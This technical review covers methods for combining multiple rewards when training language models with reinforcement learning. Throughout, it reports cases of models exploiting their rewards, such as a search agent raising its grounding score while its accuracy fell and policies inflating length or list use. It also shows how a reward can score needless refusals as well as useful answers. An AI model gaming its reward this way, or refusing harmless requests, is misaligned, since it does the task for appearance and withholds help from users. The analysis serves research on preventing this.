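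On tagged prompts, the reward does not include helpfulness, so if a question sounds risky but is harmless, a refusal scores as well as a useful answer that is equally safe. The switch also compares scores from two different models directly. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of 0.14, while a safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 receives 0.05, so the unsafe response gets the higher reward.

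The more recent *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) deals with needless refusals explicitly. It labels every training prompt as harmful or benign, rewards the model for refusing harmful prompts and penalises it for refusing benign ones. On benign prompts, answers that don't refuse also receive max(z, 0), where z is the helpfulness score standardised among the answers to that prompt. Below-average answers get 0 instead of a negative number, so they don't score worse than a refusal.

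In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, this cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) from 31.6% to 6.4%. The share of benign questions the model handled properly also rose, from 88.9% to 91.3%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as breaking the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but their other models lost some usefulness. The 7-billion-parameter version handled 93.1% of benign questions properly, down from 96.3%, and a small Llama model lost 8.3 points on school mathematics.

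### Verma's search agent

Verma's search agent, a model with 4 billion parameters, shows what can happen when several easy rewards are given unconditionally. Verma first combined the agent's five rewards in a weighted sum, and later tried standardising each one separately. The correctness reward was an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1. A grounding reward went to answers whose words appeared in the retrieved passages. The other three were penalties.

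At step 500, about 26.8% of the agent's answers to held-out questions exactly matched the reference. By step 1000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The agent could raise its total by searching sparingly and quoting its sources, whether or not it answered correctly. Around step 1302 the run collapsed, with answers reaching the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1416, so the limit was not the root cause.

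Verma then made the other four terms depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + g · (grounding − penalties), where g = F1 · σ(F1).

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The factor g is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Suppose one answer is completely wrong but has a behavioural total of 0.6, and another has an F1 of 0.5 and a behavioural total of 0. The plain sum scores the wrong answer higher, 0.6 to 0.5, while the new formula gives the wrong answer 0 and the half-right answer 0.5.

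*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that a threshold on one reward is roughly equivalent to multiplying the rewards, if they are on the same scale. Verma's formula multiplies them directly, which avoids a sudden jump. The real benefit is that partly correct answers get partial credit. Verma also argues that a smooth factor keeps the reward differentiable, but this shouldn't matter because GRPO never differentiates the reward. Multiplying by F1 alone would probably work about as well, since σ(F1) only varies between 0.5 and 0.73.

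As a side effect, the penalties shrink too, so a completely wrong answer gets no extra penalty for wasteful searching. The penalties also need a limit, because at an F1 of 1, a behavioural total below about −1.37 would make a correct answer score worse than a wrong one.

The evidence that the correctness factor helped is suggestive at best. In a later comparison, a run without it did worse but did not collapse, while a run rewarded only for F1 collapsed by about step 600 after searching far too much. The factor therefore seems to have improved the agent without being essential for preventing collapse. The final agent matched the reference answer on 28.2% of questions on average, compared with 33.9% for a published agent with 3 billion parameters, though it was ahead on two of six test sets. Verma's two evaluations of the best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of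 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not reconciled them. That 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall that first suggested the agent was exploiting its reward.

Conditional rewards fail when the model almost never answers correctly, because a group of answers that all earn nothing gives it nothing to learn from. If 1 answer in 100 is correct, a group of 16 contains at least one correct answer only 15% of the time, and a group of four only 4% of the time. Verma recommends starting with worked examples, partial credit or easier tasks, and adding the condition once the model succeeds reasonably often.

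### Reducing a reward's weight as it saturates

To use a conditional reward, developers must know in advance which reward is easy, and they can guess wrong. In the tool-calling runs in *SAW*, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and only then did the format reward begin rising rapidly. Several methods instead adjust the weights during training, using signals from the rewards.

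SA-MRPO, introduced in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measures how close each reward is to its maximum. For reward k,

s_k = (batch average − minimum) / (maximum − minimum),

and the weight on the standardised reward is w_k(1 − s_k)^γ. With γ = 0 the weights stay fixed, as in GDPO. A larger γ moves weight more strongly toward rewards with room to improve.

Suppose length and correctness both have a stated weight of 1. The length reward averages 0.96, leaving 0.04 of room to improve, and the correctness reward averages 0.36, leaving 0.64. Suppose also that a short, wrong answer has a standardised score of 1.2 for length and −0.6 for correctness.

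| γ | Weight on length | Weight on correctness | Combined score of the short, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.34 |

Training makes this answer more likely with fixed weights, but less likely with any γ above 0.25. The paper derives the value at which this effect reverses, which here is ln 2 / ln 16 = 0.25, where 2 is the ratio of the two scores' sizes and 16 is the ratio of the remaining room.

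In mathematics runs with two or three rewards, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. SA-MRPO also produced more over-long answers in 10 of the 15, though never more than 1.7%.

A further experiment, with three training runs per method, gives stronger evidence. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained with rewards for correctness and length, and each reward was averaged over evaluation problems. The last column is the sum of the two averages.

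| Method | Correctness | Length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 1.445 |
| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 | 1.437 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 | 1.462 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 | 1.456 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 | 1.439 |

Correctness varied by less than 0.01 between runs of most of these methods, so SA-MRPO's improvement over GDPO is real. But it mostly traded length score for correctness, and the sum of the two is almost the same for both methods. If a point of length is worth as much as a point of correctness, SA-MRPO gained almost nothing. Most teams would value correctness more and prefer SA-MRPO's balance. GDPO with a small fixed weight on length might have reached a similar balance, but the experiment did not test this.

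### When a reward can't reach its maximum

SA-MRPO treats the distance to a reward's stated maximum as room for improvement, but some of that distance may be impossible to close. In several of the paper's experiments, the length reward was 1 − (length/4000)² for answers of up to 4,000 tokens, so only an empty answer could score 1. If a problem needs 2,000 tokens, the best score a useful answer can get is 0.75. With γ = 0.25, length keeps 71% of its stated weight on such problems, even when no answer can usefully be shorter. A grader that wrongly rejects some good answers has the same effect.

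To test how much such errors matter, the paper set the length reward to zero on a random share of answers. Correctness hardly changed when 10% of answers were affected, but at 30% it fell by 5.9 points under GDPO, 2.3 under SAW and 2.1 under SA-MRPO with γ = 0.75. SA-MRPO therefore still lost less correctness than fixed weights, although these were single runs.

Reward models are a harder case because their scores usually have no fixed minimum or maximum. A team would have to choose reference levels, and the weights would depend on that choice.

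The method also seems risky for safety. If harmlessness averages 0.99 and γ is 0.75, its weight drops to about 3% of the stated value. The weight recovers if the average falls, but by then the model is already less safe. The paper proves that conflicting rewards can push a saturated one down and says nothing in the method prevents this. Its experiments cover correctness, length, format and whether code runs, but not harmlessness. A fixed weight or a minimum level is probably safer for a criterion that should stay near its maximum.

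### Using variation or gradients instead

*SAW* makes each weight proportional to the reward's coefficient of variation, which is √((1 − p)/p) for a pass/fail reward earned on a share p of answers. In the example above, the coefficient is 0.20 for length and 1.33 for correctness, so correctness gets about 6.5 times the weight of length, compared with four times under SA-MRPO with γ = 0.5.

The two methods differ most for rewards that answers rarely earn. SA-MRPO never raises a weight above its stated value, but the coefficient of variation has no such limit. It is 3 for a reward earned on 10% of answers and almost 10 for one earned on 1%. A large weight helps if the rare successes are real, but a reward given mostly by mistake would also get one.

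The reported gains from *SAW* are small. On tool calling, it raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points over GRPO or GDPO. On summarisation, it raised the total score out of 20 from 18.20 to 18.80 over GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 over GDPO, but the same AI judge supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. The experiments used only two rewards at a time.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use gradients instead. A reward's gradient is the change in the model's parameters that would raise that reward fastest. At each step, the method computes

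I_k = (gradient of reward k) · (sum of all the gradients),

multiplies each weight by exp(c · I_k), where c sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights to add up to one. A reward gains weight if its own gradient is large or if improving it would also improve the others.

In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, with weights that started equal and changed during training. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference was added to the weight on accuracy. With GRPO, the changing weights matched the accuracy of the best fixed weights, 83.6%, while using 650 tokens per answer instead of 831. These figures are averages over the best checkpoints from each run, so no single model necessarily achieved them.

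Computing separate gradients takes a long time. In the *SAW* experiments, gradient-based weighting added 159% to 189% to the time per training step, while weighting by the coefficient of variation added less than 3%. Changing the weights also can't remove a real conflict between criteria. In two other models, Lu and colleagues found that shortening answers consistently reduced accuracy, and their methods helped little.

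### Whether changing weights hides the objective

With fixed weights on raw rewards, a reviewer can read the intended trade-off from the training configuration. If the weights depend on how training is going, the same configuration can lead to different trade-offs, depending on which reward rises first and when training stops. This is a serious objection to the gradient-based method, which assumes no human preferences and so doesn't specify how many extra tokens to accept for a more accurate answer.

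Developers can still keep their stated priorities alongside the changing weights. *SAW* multiplies each changing weight by a fixed priority, which doesn't affect the coefficient of variation. This keeps the priority visible, although the final exchange rate between criteria still changes. Lu and colleagues offer a second method that preserves the ratios between the human-set weights. It multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest checkpoint offers a trade-off that earlier ones did not. However, a common multiplier has no effect in the usual form of GRPO, so the improvements reported with GRPO are hard to explain.

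Changing weights can also follow from a fixed objective. If SA-MRPO's weights multiplied the raw average rewards, training would be maximising

−Σ w_k (1 − s_k)^(γ+1) / (γ + 1),

because the derivative of each term with respect to s_k is exactly w_k(1 − s_k)^γ. With γ = 1, this means minimising the weighted sum of squared shortfalls. A reviewer could examine that formula as easily as a weighted sum, and it expresses a reasonable preference: the closer a criterion is to its maximum, the less a further gain is worth. The match is only approximate in practice, because SA-MRPO standardises the rewards first.

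Fixed weights don't always show how much a criterion will affect behavior, either. In Liu and colleagues' runs, halving the length weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the model's behavior. Whether weights are fixed or change during training, a team can write down beforehand how much of one reward it would trade for another, log the weights applied at each step, and use the original trade-offs to compare the finished models. Constraint methods also change their weights during training, but they do so to reach a minimum level that the team has set in advance.

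## Non-linear combinations and unreliable reward models

Even when the weights change during training, the reward at each step is still a weighted sum, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Non-linear combinations limit this. Some also reduce the effect of the reward models' errors, while others make the combined reward depend mainly on the least accurate model.

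### Log-sigmoid rewards

Much of this work starts from a transformation that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024. For each prompt they choose a reference response, and they count an answer as good on a criterion if a judge would prefer it to the reference. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of this as p_k = σ(r_k − r_k,ref), where r_k,ref is the reference response's score. The combined reward is

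log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(r_K − r_K,ref) = log(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_K).

If the judgements on different criteria are independent for any given answer, the product p₁ · … · p_K is the probability that the answer is good on all of them. Adding the transformed rewards therefore works like a logical AND. With β = 1, the exact optimum is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p₁ · … · p_K, which weights each answer's reference probability by its chance of being good on every criterion.

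Wang and colleagues compare two answers:

| Answer | Probability of good helpfulness | Probability of good harmlessness | Sum of raw score gaps | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The raw sum gives the balanced and lopsided answers the same score. With the log-sigmoid sum and β = 1, training multiplies the ratio of the balanced answer's probability to the lopsided answer's by 1.8.

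The slope of log σ(r_k − r_k,ref) is 1 − p_k, so the better an answer already is, the less a further increase in r_k adds. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Few people would notice the difference, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably. Yet the raw reward multiplies the second answer's likelihood relative to the first by ten, while the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01.

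Far below the reference, the slope is close to 1, so the formula behaves like an ordinary sum for answers that are bad on every criterion. The formula limits how much one criterion can make up for another because each criterion's contribution has a ceiling. For example, an answer that equals the reference on helpfulness can gain at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 from becoming more helpful.

The transformation doesn't correct differences in scale. In the running example, with the median scores of 3.5 and 0.8 as references, the products are 0.33 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.04 for D. A still wins, because a harmlessness score 0.6 below the reference leaves a 35% chance that a judge would prefer A. The independence assumption can also fail. If two reward models measure the same thing and both give p = 0.6, the product is 0.36, although the answer's chance of being good is still 0.6.

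### How well it works

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with two reward models of 220 million parameters, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They counted an answer as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both criteria. Training on the log-sigmoid sum produced winning answers more often than training on the best of nine weighted sums, at every strength of the KL penalty. The advantage held even when the policy stayed close to the starting model, where there was little reward hacking, so Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage there to the AND effect. As the policy moved further away, the weighted sum got worse and the gap widened. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the two small ones, so the evaluation may have missed errors that all three shared.

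The references now set the trade-off in place of the weights. A lower reference for helpfulness makes that reward saturate sooner and shifts training toward harmlessness. Teams may find "better than this response" easier to judge than an exchange rate between rewards, but they can no longer read the trade-off from the formula. The references also have to fit the prompt. When Wang and colleagues used zero as the reference for every prompt, results were worse than with the raw reward.

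A later test was less favourable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a single reward using PPO, which is older than GRPO and trains a second network to predict rewards. An AI judge then compared each trained model with the starting model.

| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
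| Raw | 0.1% |
| Standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| One model made by averaging five reward models' parameters | 60.7% |
| Range-scaled with a running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid reward prevented a collapse, but the model still ended up slightly worse than it began. The best-performing method, from Fu and colleagues, uses σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1, whereas log-sigmoid has no lower limit. They argue that very large rewards destabilise PPO's value network. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no value network.

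These results don't show that sigmoid rewards are better for combining criteria, because Fu and colleagues used only one criterion. Adding plain sigmoids would weaken the AND effect, because an answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would get the same total as one with 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 0.01 for the first answer and 0.25 for the second.

### Power means and the minimum

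Another family of formulas has a setting for how much compensation to allow. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, combine rewards with

(α₁r₁^p + … + α_K r_K^p)^(1/p), where p ≤ 1 and the weights α add up to 1.

With p = 1 this is a weighted sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product, and as p approaches −∞ it becomes the minimum. A small improvement in reward k raises the total in proportion to α_k / r_k^(1−p), so lower values of p shift training toward the lowest reward. For two rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 with equal α:

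| p | Combined reward | Value of improving the lower reward, relative to the higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 2.25 |
| −1 | 0.55 | 5.1 |
| −∞ | 0.40 | only the lower reward counts |

Xiong and Singh apply the formula to each reward's average over many answers rather than to the scores of each answer. Suppose half of a policy's answers score 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and the other half score the reverse. Both averages are 0.5, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5 even though every answer fails on one criterion. A team that wants each answer to be acceptable has to combine the scores answer by answer.

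Their method reaches the non-linear target through a series of weighted sums. Each round, it measures the policy's average rewards, finds the direction to the nearest point that meets the target, and uses that direction as the next set of weights. They tested it on Llama 2 7B with p = 0.5 and equal α for harmlessness and helpfulness. The final distance from the target was 0.015, compared with 0.078 and 0.103 for two methods based on fixed weighted sums. Training directly on the power mean ended much further away, at 1.31. The formula needs non-negative rewards, so they had replaced negative scores with zero for that run, which removed any signal about how to improve those answers. Their method minimises this same distance, so the result shows that the optimisation works, but not that people would prefer the answers.

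*FACES* (2026), on emotional-support conversations, gives a rough idea of the trade-off in using non-linear rules. It scored candidate replies on five dimensions and selected the top quarter by equal-weight mean, by geometric mean and by minimum. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the replies selected by the equal-weight mean, and the other two rules selected none. The average outcome score fell from 0.328 with the equal-weight mean to 0.317 with the geometric mean and 0.311 with the minimum. The comparison involved no training, and the 2.4% was only 11 replies.

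The minimum is the riskiest of these rules for reward models, because training follows whichever reward has the lowest score, and that may just be the worst-calibrated one. With the raw scores in the running example, harmlessness is never above helpfulness, so the minimum equals harmlessness for all four answers and D wins. Subtracting 5 from every helpfulness score leaves the Bradley–Terry preference probabilities unchanged, but it makes helpfulness the lower score for B, C and D, and A wins.

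Noise distorts the minimum even when the zero points agree. Suppose an answer deserves 0 on two criteria, and the two reward models' errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The minimum of the two rewards is then 0.40 too low on average, and nearly all of its variation comes from the noisier model. A smooth minimum, −log(exp(−r₁) + … + exp(−r_K)), spreads the influence over several rewards, and *C-MORAL* (2026) recommends it or a geometric mean for designing molecules. The smooth minimum still needs rewards on a common scale.

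### Several models of one criterion

The effect of averaging reward models depends on whether they measure the same thing. If five models all measure helpfulness, disagreement between them indicates error, and averaging reduces that error. But a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model can disagree even when both are perfectly accurate. Averaging their scores sets a trade-off between the two criteria, and penalising their disagreement would lower the reward for an answer that is much more helpful than it is harmless, or the reverse.

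A group of models for one criterion is called an ensemble. How much it helps depends on how similar the models' errors are. If J models have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then, as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out, the average has an error variance of

σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

The ensemble is therefore worth J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. In the tests, four models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8.

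*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of ensemble, each made of five reward models. In one, the members share a pretrained model and differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In the other, each member has its own pretraining run. The experiments sampled up to 64 summaries of a post, kept the one with the highest reward, and used a larger reward model to compare it with the starting model's summary. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, the chosen summary won in 85.3% of cases for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning, reward hacking was also rarest with separate pretraining.

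But the ensembles did not remove errors that all members shared:

- When the policy trained for helpfulness, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%.
- When it trained for summary quality, summaries became twice as long and copied longer stretches of the original.
- When it trained for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

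The members all scored these changes as improvements, so neither their average nor their disagreement revealed the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluator models smoothed the reward curve, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics fell, as it had with one evaluator. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles reduce reward hacking when their members are unbiased, but notes that models fine-tuned from the same base may not meet the proof's conditions.

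Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error shared by all the reward models. If every model overrates confident answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers were one point better. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact check of correctness.

Averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores gives a single reward model, so scoring takes no more compute than usual. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, this raised the win rate from 0.1% to 60.7%. However, the five models shared a base model, and merging them makes it impossible to monitor where they disagree.

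### Cautious estimates

When models of one criterion disagree, a team can use a score below their average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such rules are cases of one formula:

cautious reward = −β log(average of exp(−r/β) over the models).

A large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the result is exactly μ − s²/(2β). The paper sets β equal to the strength of the KL penalty for simplicity, but a team could choose it separately.

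Suppose five harmlessness models score one answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, and all give another answer 2. The disputed answer has the higher mean, 2.2 against 2. With β = 1, the disputed answer's cautious reward is only 0.54, so the other answer, still at 2, ranks higher. The normal approximation gives a similar 0.60. With β = 0.2, the full formula gives −0.68, but the approximation gives −5.8, far below the lowest score of −1. A variance estimate from five models is also poor, with a typical error of about 71% by Hahami and colleagues' calculation.

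They tested none of this, and experiments elsewhere give little reason to depart far from the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better on summaries with smaller reward models. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The mean picked a correct answer on 10.0% of problems and the best single judge on 7.5%. The minimum and two other weighted or cautious rules reached 10.8%, just one problem more than the mean. All the rules did poorly, since about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

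Cautious rules also depend on comparable zero points, which Bradley–Terry models lack. Taking the minimum or median across these models is therefore meaningless without a correction, though taking the mean doesn't need one. Eisenstein and colleagues made the correction during reward-model training by adding a small penalty that kept the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

### Weighting by reliability

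It seems sensible to give more weight to more accurate reward models. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ENCORE, a method that does this without measuring accuracy. Its reward model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy. The weight on rule k is proportional to exp(−H_k/2), where H_k = −Σ q log q is the entropy of the rule's scores and q is the share of answers that received each score. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same score and highest if all scores are equally common.

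Among the ten rules, those with lower entropy tended to agree more with human preferences. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. On the safety tasks of RewardBench, a test for reward models, ENCORE was 88.5% accurate, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights set by a trained network. Almost all the gain over equal weights came from one of the five task groups, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Li and colleagues did not train a policy on the combined reward.

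Low entropy alone doesn't show that a rule is reliable. Shuffling a rule's scores among the answers would destroy its accuracy but leave its entropy unchanged. A rule that gives every answer 1 has an entropy of zero and gets the largest possible weight, although it can't distinguish between answers. A pass/fail rule that splits the answers evenly and always matches human judgments has an entropy of 0.69 and gets only 71% of that weight. Li and colleagues consider constant scores unlikely in practice. A rule that ranked answers correctly and spread their scores evenly over the whole scale would have high entropy, but their theoretical argument treats high entropy as equivalent to random guessing.

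The correlation may be a property of how language models assign scores, since Li and colleagues found it with two raters from the same Llama family. It is also unclear how the correlation would carry over to ordinary reward models, whose scores are continuous. When Li and colleagues estimated a continuous version of entropy, the correlation weakened to −0.66 on one dataset. *SAW*, from the previous section, follows nearly the opposite rule by giving more weight to rewards that vary more, so spread alone can't determine which rewards to trust.

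Where human comparisons exist, it is better to measure a rule's accuracy against them directly. Li and colleagues needed such comparisons to find the correlation. With 400 labelled pairs, the standard error of a rule's accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points.

Reliability weights, even accurate ones, should only combine reward models that score the same criterion. If harmlessness is harder to judge than helpfulness, weighting the two by reliability makes the policy less harmless for reasons unrelated to the team's priorities. Poor reliability is a reason to improve the harmlessness model or to limit how far its scores can move the policy.

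### Optimising against the worst plausible reward

Robust optimisation sets such a limit explicitly. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the available reward has some correlation c with true quality on the reference policy's answers. Many possible true rewards would fit this, and they train the policy to do well under the worst of them. If R is the reward, standardised on the reference policy's answers, the guaranteed improvement in true quality is at least

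c · (average R under π) − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − (average R under π)²).

Here χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of (π/π_ref)² over the reference policy's answers, minus 1. The second term penalises movement that the reward doesn't justify.

A team should change its policy more gradually when it trusts its reward less. In the running example, suppose helpfulness is the only reward, the reference policy gives each answer a probability of 25%, and c is 0.4. Moving all the probability to A could lower true quality by up to 0.40 standard deviations, while giving A, B, C and D probabilities of 50%, 30%, 20% and 0% guarantees an improvement of 0.29. If c were 0.9, choosing A every time would guarantee an improvement of 0.80.

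This method had a better worst case than an ensemble in a language-model test with a 70-million-parameter reward model, where an 8-billion-parameter model stood in for true quality. The ensemble improved true quality only slightly. The worst-case comparison favours this method, though, because it optimises for the worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng also developed a version for several known criteria with uncertain weights, which is closer to the problem of combining rewards. They tested it only in simulations, such as traffic control and pandemic policy, where it lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a criterion missing from training.

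Choosing c is difficult in practice. A correlation measured on the reference policy's answers is weak evidence about unusual answers that appear later in training, and Liu, Sun and Zheng had to search over several values of c. Their method also has to estimate how much more often the policy produces each answer than the reference does, which requires another network and more computation.

### When to use each method

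| Method | Most useful when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid sum | each criterion has a clear "good enough" response | the exchange rate is harder to see, and scale errors remain |
| Power mean | scores have a true zero and balance matters | one more setting to choose, and no negative scores |
| Minimum | a few well-calibrated scores share a scale | the lowest or noisiest reward controls training |
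| Mean of an ensemble | the models make different errors | more computation, and shared errors remain |
| Averaged parameters | scoring has to be cheap | no disagreement to monitor |
| Cautious estimate | disagreement is a good sign of error | good but unusual answers lose reward |
| Reliability weights | several models measure one criterion | labelled comparisons, and a distorted trade-off if used across criteria |
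| Robust optimisation | the reward's correlation with true quality is roughly known | smaller improvements and more computation |

A team can combine these methods by first merging the models for each criterion and then combining the criteria. With log-sigmoid rewards, the result depends on whether the team averages the scores before or after transforming them. Suppose one harmlessness model scores an answer 3 points above the reference and another scores it 3 points below. Averaging first gives log σ(0) = −0.69, while transforming first gives an average of −1.55, so transforming first lowers the reward when the models disagree, without a separate penalty.

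## Setting minimum levels and optimising the rest

A team may know how harmless its model has to be without knowing how much helpfulness it would give up for a little more harmlessness. It can then set a minimum for the harmlessness reward and maximise helpfulness within that limit. Training finds the weight on the harmlessness reward that keeps the policy at the minimum. But the minimum usually applies to an average over many answers, so individual answers can still be harmful.

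### From a floor to a weight

Let r₁ be the reward to maximise and b_k the floor for each other reward r_k. The problem is to maximise

(average of r₁) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to (average of r_k) ≥ b_k for every other reward.

The usual method moves the floors into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = (average of r₁) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ λ_k · [(average of r_k) − b_k].

Each λ_k is a multiplier and can't be negative. Training changes the policy to raise L and the multipliers to lower it. The derivative of L with respect to λ_k is the expression in square brackets, so a step of size α against it gives

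λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + α · [b_k − (average of r_k)]).

The multiplier rises while the average is below the floor and falls once it is above. When the multipliers are fixed, the floors are constants, and the best policy is the exact optimum for a weighted sum with weights λ_k (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*). Each multiplier is therefore an ordinary weight whose value is found during training.

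In the running example, suppose the reference policy gives each answer a probability of 25%, β is 1, the harmlessness floor is 0.7 and α is 10. Suppose also that the policy reaches its exact optimum after every update.

| Multiplier | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | Shortfall | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.62 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 4.09 |
| 4.09 | 4.19 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 4.97 |
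| 4.97 | 3.85 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 5.12 |

The multiplier settles at about 5.18. A fixed weight of 5.18 would have produced the same policy, but someone would have had to guess that value. The units of the harmlessness score don't affect the policy. If every harmlessness score and the floor were ten times as large, the final multiplier would be a tenth as large, which would cancel the change.

The final multiplier, 5.18, is also the rate at which raising the floor lowers the best achievable value of helpfulness minus the KL penalty. Raising the floor from 0.70 to 0.71 lowers that value by about 0.05 (5.18 × 0.01). The rate climbs steeply as the floor approaches 1, the highest harmlessness score of any answer.

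| Floor on harmlessness | Final multiplier | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.80 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.90 | 12.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | 21.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 42 | 1.2 |

If the policy would meet the minimum anyway, the multiplier is zero and that reward does not affect training. With GRPO, the trainer has to compute the shortfall from raw scores, because scores standardised within a group always average zero.

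### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models. Annotators ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. The labels give the cost model a meaningful zero, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry model lacks, because training pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. The constraint is an upper limit on the average cost, which is the same as a floor with the sign reversed.

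They update the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit).

This keeps λ positive, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to recover. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 points over the limit, a multiplier of 1 rises by about 8% in one update, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 0.8%. *Safe RLHF* also divides the policy's update by 1 + λ, so a large multiplier doesn't produce large steps. *Safe RLHF-V*, a 2025 extension to models that handle images, keeps the same multiplier update.

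Three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, cut the share of harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also added new preference data, and the last two added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

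In a more direct test, Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one criterion at the other's expense. As judged by GPT-4, weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. This is a little surprising, because a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier has the same exact optimum. Perhaps an untested weight between 2 and 5 would have done better, or perhaps a changing weight helps a real network get closer to the optimum.

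### Holding a reward where it stops being useful

A constraint can also stop training from raising a reward too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) look for each reward's proxy point, the value beyond which raising the reward lowers true quality.

They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with the real reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. To find the proxy points, they trained on each reward alone with no KL penalty and scored the model throughout training on a separate measure of quality. As each reward increased, quality rose and then fell. They fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards and took its highest point, at 0.23 for overlap and 0.48 for intent. This joint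 point differed from the separate ones because the rewards were correlated, and training toward it gave better results.

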